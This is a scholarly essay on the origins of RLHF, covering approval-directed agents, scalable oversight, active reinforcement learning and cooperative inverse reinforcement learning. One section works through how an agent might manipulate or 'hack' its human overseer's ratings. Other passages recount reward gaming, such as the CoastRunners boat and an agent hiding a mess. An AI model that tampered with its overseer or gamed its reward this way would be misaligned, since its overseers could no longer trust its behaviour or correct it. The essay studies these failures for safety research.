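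Arthur isn't short-sighted if Hugh rates actions as Christiano intended, giving a higher rating to whichever action Hugh expects to have better consequences. If Hugh foresaw the second step and had no objection to it, he would rate $x$ highest, and both agents would choose $x$. Arthur relies on Hugh to look ahead, whereas the 2017 agent looks ahead for itself, using a model of what people like to see.

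In practice the contrast was less sharp. When the contractors rewarded progress towards overtaking in Enduro, the reward included some of their own foresight. And if a task consists of a single step, as when a program gives one answer to one question, there is nothing to add up, so the two agents choose alike. Christiano had this case in mind in *Efficient feedback*. Someone could therefore move from approval to a learned reward and notice little change until they applied the method to a game or a robot.

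The judging also differs. Hugh is supposed to spend hours considering actions that Arthur has not yet taken, while the contractors in 2017 spent seconds on each judgement of what the agent had already done. Christiano's original safety argument depended on careful judgement of each action before it happened, so the 2017 experiments don't test it.

Researchers have since returned to judging one action at a time. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). MONA trains an agent to choose each action based on whether a person thinks it is generally a good one, to stop the agent from gaming its reward over several steps. MONA came too late to influence the 2017 paper, but it closely resembles the part of Christiano's proposal that the paper left out.

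### Could Arthur manipulate Hugh?

Christiano had written in the essay that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements, but readers soon objected that Arthur might learn to influence the ratings. Perhaps Arthur could show Hugh an argument so persuasive that Hugh would approve of anything, or seize the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings. One reader thought Christiano's claim was too strong because Arthur seemed to him to be an ordinary reward-maximiser that cares only about the next reward, and such an agent will still cheat if it can do so in one step.

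Christiano replied that an action can get a higher rating either because Hugh likes it or because it changes Hugh. A reward-maximiser counts both effects, but Arthur is supposed to count only the first, since Hugh also rates the actions that Arthur did not take. Suppose Hugh would rate $x$ at 0.5 and $y$ at 0.6, but taking $x$ would make him raise all his ratings by 0.2. A reward-maximiser expects 0.7 from $x$ and takes it. Arthur compares Hugh's ratings of both actions either before the change, when they are 0.5 and 0.6, or after it, when they are 0.7 and 0.8. In both cases $y$ is ahead by 0.1, so Arthur takes $y$.

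This does not always protect Hugh. In a second example, Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh, and the hacked Hugh would have different tastes. Say the real Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.8 and hacking 0.1, while the hacked Hugh would rate them 0.2 and 1. A reward-maximiser compares 0.8 with 1 and hacks. Arthur doesn't know which Hugh will enter the ratings, because that depends on what Arthur is about to do. If Arthur puts the probability of a hack at $p$, the expected ratings are:

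- doing nothing: $0.8(1-p)+0.2p$
- hacking: $0.1(1-p)+1\cdot p$

Hacking becomes the better choice once $p$ is above about 47 per cent. Arthur will therefore leave Hugh alone if it thinks it is unlikely to hack, but expecting to hack gives it a reason to do so, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. Christiano agreed that examples gave much weaker protection than the other versions of his proposal. He put more trust in making each action too small to contain a whole plan for taking control, and in having Hugh rate each action as he would if it had not been taken.

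The essay already mentions related dangers. Someone other than Hugh might enter false ratings, for instance, and Arthur might act on them as soon as it expected them. Thinking for a very long time might also change what Hugh cares about, so Christiano preferred to imagine him spending a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

Another objection is that Arthur may have internal goals. To predict Hugh's ratings well, a program might pursue accurate prediction as a goal and choose its calculations accordingly. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule to the calculations, so that Arthur performs each one because Hugh would approve of it. The rule can't apply at every level, since a computer can't consult Hugh before moving each number in its memory. Christiano pointed out that an agent with goals also runs on simple instructions at the lowest level. He still regarded the question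 of internal goals as probably the most important one to follow up.

A reader commenting on *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur differs from an upload, a computer simulation of the mind of Hugh, the overseer. The two could achieve nearly the same things if Arthur predicted Hugh perfectly, as Christiano says in the essay. But Arthur only needs to predict Hugh's ratings, which should take much less computation than simulating his whole mind, and it can aim for the ratings Hugh would give if he had more time and help.

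Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that agents of this general type would be as robust as Christiano hoped. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano says Yudkowsky's objection seemed to be about how a program would generalise while learning to predict a human. The 2017 team had a modest problem of that sort when it trained reward models only on early feedback. Asking people for feedback throughout training helps, as long as they can recognise the mistake.

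### Traces in the 2017 wording

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* contains other traces of Christiano's vocabulary besides the term "human overseer". Its abstract says that the method reduces "the cost of human oversight" enough for practical use. OpenAI's announcement of the work uses the word "approve".

These parallels are weak evidence of influence. "Approve" is the obvious verb for someone who likes what a machine has done, and "oversight" was also a term in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so the 2017 paper could have taken it from there. The meaning had also shifted. Hugh's considered opinion defines what Arthur should do, while the 2017 overseers mostly followed written instructions about what counted as good play.

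The ideas in the later posts are better evidence of influence than their wording. Before the 2017 paper, one of its authors had proposed learning a model of human preferences, training an agent on it in parallel, using comparisons because ratings are hard to give, and choosing questions carefully. He probably drew on these ideas when he worked on a project that did the same things. This is still an inference, since five other people worked on the paper.

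The posts also affect how to read the paper's statement that its algorithm follows the approach of Akrour's team. Christiano mentions neither Akrour nor Wilson in *Efficient feedback* or *Optimizing with comparisons*, even though he compares his plans with existing research on active and semi-supervised learning. He may have known their work and left it out of an informal post. But it is also quite possible that he came up with the general design himself and later recognised that others had done so first. His posts don't include short clips or rewards that add up over time, so the academic papers remain the more likely source for those.

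## What led the authors to start the project?

Christiano's ideas about saving human effort reached the research literature in June 2016, a year before the 2017 preprint. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system might cause harm by accident and suggested experiments on each. Amodei, then at Google, was one of the two lead authors, and Christiano, then at Berkeley, was one of the other four. One of the five problems is very nearly the same as the one the 2017 team worked on.

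### When careful judgement costs too much

Their running example is a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put a phone aside for its owner. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy the user was after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on every practice run, so the robot has to train on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. But a robot trained this way may hide a mess under the rug.

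Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight. Someone can recognise good work, but it's impractical for them to check it often, which makes this different from the problem of a badly written reward function.

To study it, they proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the setup from Christiano's posts in which the agent seldom sees its reward. An agent that sees the reward for 100 of its 1,000 attempts could ignore the other 900, but it would then learn very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward. They were most interested in the version where the agent chooses which rewards to see.

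The first method they listed was to train a model on the known rewards and use its predictions for the rest, trusting them less where the model is unsure. The next was to have the agent ask for the rewards that would teach the model most. Together these make up much of the 2017 design. They thought the approach "may be eminently feasible", because many reinforcement learning algorithms already train something like a reward predictor. They also noted that Christian Daniel's team had studied a version with direct human feedback, so two of the 2017 authors knew Daniel's work a year before they cited it again on how to choose questions.

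The experiments they suggested for scalable oversight get harder step by step, and the 2017 team ran something close to each of them.

| Suggested in 2016 | Done in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole or swing up a pendulum, with the reward shown for a random 10 per cent of attempts | A pendulum was one of the eight robot tasks |
| Learn Atari games from a few well-chosen rewards, for example when enemy ships blow up in Space Invaders | Seven Atari games, including Space Invaders, with the score hidden |
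| Learn a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion, from rewards that a person gives directly | Walking and hopping robots, and a backflip that had no written reward |

Pendulums, Atari games and simulated robots were standard tests, so a match on any one of them means little. The resemblance is more telling because the projects also shared the purpose of finding out how little feedback an agent needs. The 2017 team went well below 10 per cent. Leike and colleagues said that people generally had to review only around 0.1 per cent of an agent's behaviour.

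But when the agent in the 2016 paper sees a true reward, it receives it as a number. Amodei and colleagues imagined the agent asking how many points it had just scored. Their discussion of oversight doesn't suggest showing a person two clips and asking which is better. Their paper can account for the reward model, the choice of questions and the interest in saving human time, but the comparisons must have come from somewhere else, such as Christiano's posts or the research on preferences.

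The discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of the authors, according to a footnote that links to Christiano's blog. This footnote is the clearest printed connection between his posts and the 2017 paper.

Amodei and colleagues also foresaw one of the 2017 results. To keep agents from tampering with their own reward, they considered training a reward function in advance and then freezing it, but warned that it could then learn nothing more, which might create other weaknesses. In 2017, a Pong agent trained on a reward model that had stopped receiving feedback kept up the same rally endlessly.

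They also mentioned CIRL as a way to stop an agent from harming other people's interests while it does its job, but they did not include it in the discussion of oversight.

### Paying to see the reward

Leike had worked on the same problem separately while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on the long-term prospects of humanity. He co-authored *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which was presented at a workshop in 2016. In the paper, an agent chooses an action at each step and also decides whether to accept a fixed penalty $c$ to see the reward. It earns the reward either way, but learns how large it was only if it accepts the penalty.

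The simplest case is a row of slot machines with different average payouts. Over $n$ plays, the agent tries to keep down its expected loss compared with someone who always plays the best machine and never pays to look:

$$\text{Regret}_n=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\mu^*-R_t+c\,Q_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best machine's average payout, $R_t$ is the payout on play $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 if it doesn't.

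Suppose two machines have average payouts of 0.7 and 0.5, and an agent must pay 2 each time it looks at a payout. An agent that never looks and settles on the worse machine for 10,000 plays loses 2,000 compared with playing the better one. Another agent looks at 50 payouts from each machine, which costs 200, plus 10 for the plays on the worse machine. If it then picks the better machine, its total loss is 210.

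It is hard for the agent to know when to stop looking. One more payout will rarely change its mind about which machine is best, so a single look seems worthless even when fifty looks would be well worth the money. Krueger and colleagues therefore had the agent estimate the number of looks in a row, $\hat m$, that it would take to change its mind. It keeps paying as long as

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\times(\text{expected loss from settling now}),$$

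where $\alpha$ is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to pay. If $c$ is 2 and $\hat m$ is 40, the looks would cost 80. With $\alpha$ at 1 and an expected loss of 300, the agent goes on looking. This rule never quite beat the best of the other methods they tried, but it held up better when the cost changed.

In larger problems, some rewards aren't worth knowing. A chess player sees the starting position in every game, so the reward for being there can't affect any decision. Krueger and colleagues tested this on a corridor that ends in a fork, where the agent should ask only about the rewards at the fork's two ends. Methods that valued each reward separately did well there. On a plain chain of ten situations, agents using those methods asked too many questions, and a cruder method that set the same limit for every situation did better. Krueger and colleagues warned against treating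 these small tests as a rigorous evaluation.

The 2017 team found that questions have to continue throughout training. In the slot machine problem, by contrast, the best strategy is to pay to look for a while and then never again. Once an agent stops looking, it learns nothing new and has fewer and fewer plays left in which to use an answer, so a look that wasn't worth paying for before won't be worth it later.

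Krueger and colleagues also assumed that the person answers immediately and only about what the agent is doing at that moment. They acknowledged that keeping someone on call is expensive and that an agent may act too fast for a person to follow. They planned to look at questions about past behaviour later. Recorded clips solve both problems because people can judge them later and at their own pace.

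*Active Reinforcement Learning* probably had little direct influence on the algorithm, since the 2017 team chose its questions in a much rougher way. But it cites TAMER, Daniel's paper, and a 2013 survey of preference-based reinforcement learning by Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz. Leike had therefore co-authored a paper that cited the academic research on preferences before the 2017 project, while Christiano's posts on feedback and comparisons mention neither Akrour nor Wilson. It seems likely that the academic work reached the team through Leike, though nobody has said so.

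The Future of Life Institute, which funds research on the risks of AI, supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work of Krueger, Evans and Salvatier. Research on scarce feedback had thus begun to receive AI safety funding before OpenAI and DeepMind worked on it together.

### A boat that never finished its race

By the end of 2016 Amodei had moved to OpenAI, where he saw an agent exploit a badly chosen reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which he wrote with Jack Clark, describes the agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into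 other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei listed three remedies OpenAI was exploring. An agent could learn from demonstrations, learn from people's feedback, or train on many similar games and pick up a common-sense idea of what such games reward. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

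This post is dated 21 December 2016, less than six months before the preprint. In it, one of the preprint's authors was already presenting human feedback as a remedy for bad rewards, but he gave it no priority over the other two remedies. The feedback he described was a rating of whole episodes, or a person sharing the controls with the agent. Nothing in the post suggests that OpenAI had already settled on comparing clips.

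### Christiano's account

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gives the fullest account of how the project began. He writes that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the highly rated ones. He contrasts this with trying to write down human values in a formula.

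He expected simple versions to run into trouble eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well only until it could do serious harm. He hoped more elaborate methods would help, such as iterated amplification, in which a person and an AI system work together to produce better judgements, which are then used to train the next system. All the methods he had in mind needed an agent that could learn from expensive human evaluation. But before 2017, he says, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to get them interested.

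Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He first considered having a program give the feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people straight away would be more compelling.

Christiano's original plan closely resembles the Atari experiment from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which an agent learns from a few rewards supplied by the game. That paper left human judges for a later stage, and Amodei in effect advised Christiano to skip ahead to that stage. This suited Christiano's purpose, because if the experiment had used a synthetic judge, researchers could still have doubted that real people could do the job.

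The synthetic judge in the published experiments may be left over from the first plan. But it would also have made sense in a study that was about people from the start, so it doesn't prove the story.

Christiano wrote the 2023 post to answer critics who thought that RLHF had made AI products more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. He therefore had a strong reason to present the early work as a step towards safety. But his slides from January 2017, *Scalable AI control*, predate the project, and the first unsolved problem he lists in them is that an expert must be able to train a weaker agent. So he already had the ambition he described in 2023 before ChatGPT was released.

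The slides also show why he cared so much about efficiency. He wanted a safe version of whatever kind of AI turned out to work, nearly as efficient as the original. If it were much less efficient, developers would be tempted to skimp on safety. Reducing human effort was therefore part of the safety plan as well as a practical convenience.

The claim that other researchers thought human evaluation impractical is harder to check, because it rests on one person's memory of private conversations. It also makes the project look bolder. The claim is believable, since earlier experiments with human trainers or simulated experts had mostly used small tasks, but not everyone can have held that view. Daniel had used people's ratings to train a robot to grasp objects, and in 2016 Christiano's co-authors had called reward prediction feasible.

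His memory of Amodei's advice is more convincing because he credits a colleague with a decision that turned out to be important, and people are less likely to invent a story in which someone else had the better idea.

### Two threads

Christiano gave a shorter account in a 2023 interview with TIME, describing two lines of work that led to the project. One was his own long effort to work out how AI might be aligned with human intentions, in which RLHF was "a very early and natural step". The other was earlier work on learning values from people, usually in much simpler settings. He said a community, "especially in robotics", was working on how to learn reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify.

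He said the project then turned to the two areas where deep reinforcement learning worked best, games and simulated robots. His account agrees with the 2017 paper's claim to have scaled up earlier methods. It also adds that Christiano had come to human feedback through his own thinking about safety, which the paper doesn't mention.

"Robotics" could refer to several kinds of work. Akrour's team trained small robots from preferences, and Daniel's team used ratings to teach a robot to grasp. But inverse reinforcement learning was also popular in robotics, and "learning values from humans" describes it at least as well. The phrase supports the claim that academic work on learning rewards mattered, but it doesn't identify which work.

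Neither account mentions CIRL. The omission is only limited evidence that CIRL wasn't an influence, because Christiano doesn't name Akrour, Wilson or Knox either. He was explaining to general readers, or to critics of RLHF, why the work was worth doing, and had little reason to list its technical sources. *TIME* also condensed the interview. Still, if he had seen the project as an attempt to put CIRL into practice, he would probably have said so when describing how it began.

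Christiano gave this account about six years after the events, when RLHF had become famous and *TIME* was introducing him as one of its principal architects. The slides, the posts and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* support what he says about his own ideas. There is much less evidence to check what he says about events inside OpenAI in early 2017.

### What Amodei and Leike said

In 2017, Amodei explained his reasons to *WIRED*, saying that the best response to worries about AI is to "study the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today" (quoted in Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse*, 2017). He thought this saner than warning about a problem that might arise in 50 years. The racing boat is a good example of a mundane failure. Before the project, he and his co-authors had made a similar argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, writing that talk of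 extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. His explanation to *WIRED* concerns his general approach to safety, though, and not the origin of the method.

The earliest statement from the DeepMind side is Leike, Martic and Legg's announcement of 12 June 2017, the day the preprint appeared. They called the paper the first results of a collaboration with OpenAI on AI safety, and explained the collaboration by saying that safety research should be open so that good practices spread widely. They referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for background, so the DeepMind authors themselves publicly connected the project with that paper.

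Leike gives two reasons for the work in an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). In the short term, it could solve tasks that are hard to specify. In the longer term, he wanted to know what goal to give an AI with general, human-like abilities, and saw learning from feedback as a small step towards an answer. His example was a household robot whose owner could tell it what to do without being an expert in reinforcement learning. The interview was probably recorded some months before it was published, since Leike calls the 2017 paper recent and says the collaboration has only just begun.

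Leike also said this direction "wasn't explored very much before". That fits Christiano's memory of sceptical colleagues better than it fits the 2017 paper's list of earlier work. Leike had cited some of that work in 2016, so he was probably thinking of safety research or large neural networks, not learning from human feedback in general.

He also knew about CIRL. His technical note *General Cooperative Inverse RL Convergence*, which came out of a workshop on specifying preferences, extends the framework to agents that can't observe everything around them. The note builds on a paper he co-wrote in 2016, so it dates from 2016 or later and may not predate the 2017 project.

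In 2016 the problem of "scalable oversight" was that good judgements took too much effort to give often. The 2017 experiments addressed that problem, on tasks where contractors could usually see which clip was better. By 2023 the term had taken on a more ambitious meaning. Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told Wiblin that RLHF would not be enough for systems whose work people can no longer judge, and used "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps people to evaluate AI. Christiano's slides show that he was already thinking about assisted judgement when the 2017 experiments began, but the experiments did not test it.

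### Which laboratory began it?

Christiano doesn't mention DeepMind in his 2023 account of the first project, and he mentions Leike only as the person who took over his team at OpenAI in 2021. But three of the paper's six authors were at DeepMind, and Leike is listed second, which in machine learning usually indicates a large share of the work. Christiano may have left DeepMind out because he was describing his own career.

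Contacts between the two groups went back at least a year. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and his co-authors thank Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, for detailed feedback. They also thank David Krueger, who would soon write with Leike about agents that incur a penalty each time they observe a reward. Christiano had done a small part of his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at OpenAI before 2017.

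The joint experiments seem to have moved quickly. Christiano's slides from January 2017 still list his affiliation as Berkeley, and Filan, who interviewed him in 2021, says that Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2017. If the project began after he arrived, as he implies, the team had less than six months to design the method, hire contractors, run the experiments and write the paper.

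Neither the announcements of June 2017 nor the paper itself establishes who approached whom, or who first suggested comparing clips. DeepMind could have joined a project that OpenAI had already planned, or the two laboratories could equally have agreed to work together on safety and then chosen human feedback as their subject. Leike had his own reasons to propose it, having just written about agents with scarce rewards. Christiano remembers discussing the design with his manager at OpenAI, which suggests the project began there, but that conversation could have taken place before or after DeepMind became involved.

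## Is the method a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of CIRL. Whether they were right depends on whether "work" means the problem or the algorithm. CIRL describes a problem, and an algorithm can fit the description while solving only part of the problem.

### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with the example of a robot watching someone make coffee. Using inverse reinforcement learning, the robot would infer that the person wants coffee. If it adopted that goal as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of helping the person. Giving the robot the goal of satisfying the person's wishes easily fixes this. A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person works as efficiently as possible,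 but making coffee quickly is a bad way to teach it. The robot would learn more if the person stopped to show it where the spare coffee is, and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol does.

They therefore defined a game for two players, the human $H$ and the robot $R$. It consists of:

- a set of world states $s$;
- a set of actions $a^H$ for the human and a set of actions $a^R$ for the robot;
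- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters $\theta$, and a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ that depends on them;
- a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. It can be one number, such as the value of paperclips relative to staples, or all the weights of a neural network. The human knows $\theta$. The robot knows only the prior. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises

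$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Because the human and the robot share a reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither activity needs a separate reward.

Games in which players know different things are usually very hard to solve, and general algorithms for them take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. A CIRL game is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing that the human knows and the robot doesn't. The game can be treated as if a coordinator, who sees only what both players see, directed them. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. The human takes the action listed for the true $\theta$, and the coordinator can then rule out every $\theta$ for which the rule listed a different action.

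The coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the situation, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The hidden states are the pairs $(s,\theta)$, so a game with 100 world states and 20 possible rewards has 2,000 of them. The best policies can therefore depend on only the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the players don't need to remember the whole history.

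The reduced problem is still large. If the human can answer only "left" or "right" and there are 20 possible rewards, the coordinator has $2^{20}$ rules, more than a million, to choose from at every step. Because the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) looked for a method that needs less computation in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coordinator is also imaginary, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy.

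### When an expert is a poor teacher

Their best-known result comes from a small example in which a human and then a robot make staples and paperclips. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

A human with $\theta=0.49$ likes staples very slightly better than paperclips. If she acts as an expert who ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that $\theta$ is below one half, estimates it at 0.25 on average, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each item would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot then makes 50 of each and she gains 4.1.

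Making staples leads to 92 staples in total, worth $92(1-\theta)$. Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. Teaching with the mixed choice is therefore better when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, $51/92$ (about 0.55). An expert acting alone would make the mixed choice only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran an experiment on a grid of squares. A simulated human steers a robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then continues alone from a random square. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the robot's position. One version of the human takes the best route. The other picks the route $\tau$ that maximises

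$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the route, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the human gives up to be understood. In the illustrated example, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The teacher instead visits both good areas.

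They tried both versions on 500 randomly drawn rewards. Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate, and two distances between that estimate and the true reward. All the differences were highly significant ($F>962$, $p<0.0001$). The robot did best when it modeled the human as good but not perfect. If it assumed perfection, many different rewards led to the same predicted route, and the human had no way to show the robot which was right.

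In this experiment the human was a program that knew how the robot would interpret each route. The experiment shows how much a robot can gain from good teaching, but not that people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do expect experienced users to try.

### Putting comparisons into the game

The 2017 paper gives only a hint of how its method would fit cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: the human is allowed to do nothing except state preferences. The table gives the remaining details.

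| Part of the CIRL game | Counterpart in the 2017 work |
|---|---|
| World state | The Atari game or simulated robot, plus any clips waiting for an answer |
| Robot's actions | A joystick move or a set of joint forces, and a pair of clips to send, if any |
| Human's actions | "Left", "right", "tie", "can't tell" or no answer |
| Reward parameters $\theta$ | Whatever determines how good the person thinks each moment of behaviour is |
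| Shared reward | $r_\theta(o,a)$, minus a cost $c$ for each question |
| Prior | The probability of each reward function before anyone answers |
| Discount factor | 0.99 in the Atari games, 0.995 in the robot tasks |

The human's answers change nothing in the Atari game, so they affect the reward only by changing what the robot believes. The cost $c$ is a natural addition, since Christiano and colleagues say informally that the agent should ask as few questions as possible.

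The construction assumes that the person's choices come from one fixed reward function, so no $\theta$ exists for someone whose preferences are circular. It also assumes that there is only one person. In the 2017 experiments, several contractors might judge the same training run, and Christiano and colleagues name inconsistency between them as one possible reason why human answers sometimes did worse than synthetic ones.

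A CIRL human also sees the whole state and everything the robot does, while the contractors saw a second or two of video. This difference affected the robot tasks, whose standard reward functions penalise large joint forces. The 2017 team removed this penalty because contractors could not see forces in a video, and so could not have expressed a preference about them.

The 2017 method also lacks a prior over reward functions. The shape of the neural network and the penalty on large weights have a similar effect, since they make some reward functions easier to learn than others, but nobody can derive a probability from them. The delay before each answer is less of a problem, because the state can include recorded clips.

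Most of these difficulties disappear with the synthetic judge, which has one fixed reward and access to everything that affects that reward. The construction works as a description of the problem, though it idealises real people slightly more than CIRL already does.

### Acting on the average

The answer is different for the algorithm. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions and assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible reward functions. Action $a$ gives a reward of 10 under the first function and −20 under the second, while action $b$ gives 2 under both. Asking the human a question reduces the agent's reward by 1.

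An agent that acts on the average reward compares

$$a:\ 0.6\times10+0.4\times(-20)=-2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad b:\ 2$$

and takes $b$. An agent that asks first can take $a$ when $a$ is good and $b$ otherwise, so it expects

$$0.6\times10+0.4\times2-1=5.8$$

One comparison is enough to show which reward function the person has. When shown a clip of $a$ and a clip of $b$, a person with the first function picks $a$ and a person with the second picks $b$. The answer raises the expected reward by 4.8, before subtracting the penalty for asking. An agent that solved the game would therefore ask if the penalty were 1, and take $b$ without asking if it were 5.

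If people answer at random as often as the 2017 paper assumes, about 5 per cent of the answers to this question would be wrong. Asking is then worth about 5.1 instead of 5.8, still far better than 2. A second question would take away more than it added, because after one answer even complete certainty would add only about 0.75 if the person had picked $a$ and about 0.6 if the person had picked $b$.

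The 2017 agent makes no such calculation. It receives one averaged reward and maximises it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which has no way to take into account that an answer may be coming. A separate process sends the questions, at a rate set in advance. In the robot tasks the rate after $T$ frames is proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T+2\times10^6}$$

so it halves by 2 million frames and falls to a quarter by 6 million, however unsure the reward models still are. The process would send the comparison of $a$ and $b$ just as readily at a price of 5 as at a price of 1.

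The process also does not check whether an answer could change what the agent does. An agent that solved the game would not ask which of two clumsy falls is worse once it had stopped falling over. The process can also miss comparisons that would change the agent's behaviour, because the clips show what the agent ordinarily does, and an agent that has settled on $b$ seldom produces a clip of $a$. The comparisons of random behaviour at the start and the incentive to explore make this less likely.

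Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the human has stopped giving information, the robot does best by maximising the mean reward under its belief, so $b$ is then the right choice. Acting on the average loses reward only while an answer from the human could still change the decision.

But Christiano and colleagues rescale each model's output before averaging, so their average is not quite the mean in that theorem. If two of the three models have learned the first reward function in the example and one has learned the second, the plain average is 0 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. Rescaling each model's two values to have an average of 0 and a spread of 1 gives +1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$ in the first two models, and the reverse in the third. The new average is one third for $a$ and minus one third for $b$, so the agent takes $a$. The rescaled values no longer show that the possible loss is much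 larger than the possible gain. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two actions, while in practice the rescaling covers many situations, but it shows that the method was not designed to weigh risks under uncertainty.

None of this did much harm in 2017, because a bad move in a simulator hurts nobody, the agent can try again, and only the finished policy matters. Human answers also cost little, so asking fewer questions would have saved little. But for a robot working in someone's kitchen, a loss of 20 might be an injury.

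### The judge who might be teaching

The 2017 formula treats a person's answers as noisy measurements that don't depend on what the agent might learn from them. The instructions encouraged contractors to answer this way, telling them to judge only what they saw happen and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

People can still teach when they are limited to comparisons. Someone who wants a robot to run may prefer a clip in which it stands up, even if it runs in neither clip, because standing is the next thing to learn. The researchers' instruction to prefer an upright "Ant" amounted to this kind of teaching.

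The reward model learns from such answers that standing is good in itself. An agent that solved the cooperative game would instead allow for the possibility that the person was encouraging a step towards the goal. Learning to value standing helped with the Ant, since standing upright was such a step. It could go wrong if the agent found a way to collect the reward for that step repeatedly.

A model that treats the human as part of the environment is closer to a 2014 framework by Alan Fern, Prasad Tadepalli and two colleagues than to CIRL. In that framework, an assistant helps someone whose goal it cannot see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a special case of CIRL and say the main difference is that it models the human as part of the environment, which leaves out any incentive for the human to teach. Fern and Tadepalli also wrote, with Wilson, the 2012 paper whose clip comparisons the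 2017 team followed.

### One module or two

Rohin Shah and several colleagues compared the two kinds of design in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). On the podcast TalkRL, Shah said that the models of assistance were not new and that the paper's purpose was to explain why he preferred them. He described the usual alternative as a system with two separate modules, one that works out what people want and one that then tries to do it. The 2017 paper's reward model and policy fit that description well. In an assistance game, by contrast, a single policy decides when to find out more and when to act.

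*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from Shah's paper that makes the relation more exact. If the human's policy is fixed, finding the robot's best response to it is the same as solving a single-agent POMDP with hidden reward parameters.

The 2017 method does fix the human's policy. Write $P_\theta$ for the probability that the choice formula gives to the left clip when the reward is $r_\theta$. With the allowance for random answers, the person's policy is

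$$\pi_H(\text{left}\mid\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\theta)=0.9\,P_\theta[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+0.05$$

A robot that solved the POMDP would start from its prior $b(\theta)$ and update it after each answer:

$$b(\theta\mid\text{answer})\ \propto\ b(\theta)\;\pi_H(\text{answer}\mid\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\theta)$$

After many answers, the belief in a given $\theta$ is proportional to its prior times the product of these probabilities. The 2017 loss is minus the logarithm of that product, leaving aside ties, for which the formula has no separate term. So training the reward model means looking for the $\theta$ that makes the people's answers most probable. This is part of solving the POMDP, with three good guesses in place of a full range of beliefs. The method leaves out planning, in which the robot would work out how its beliefs might change and what it should do to change them.

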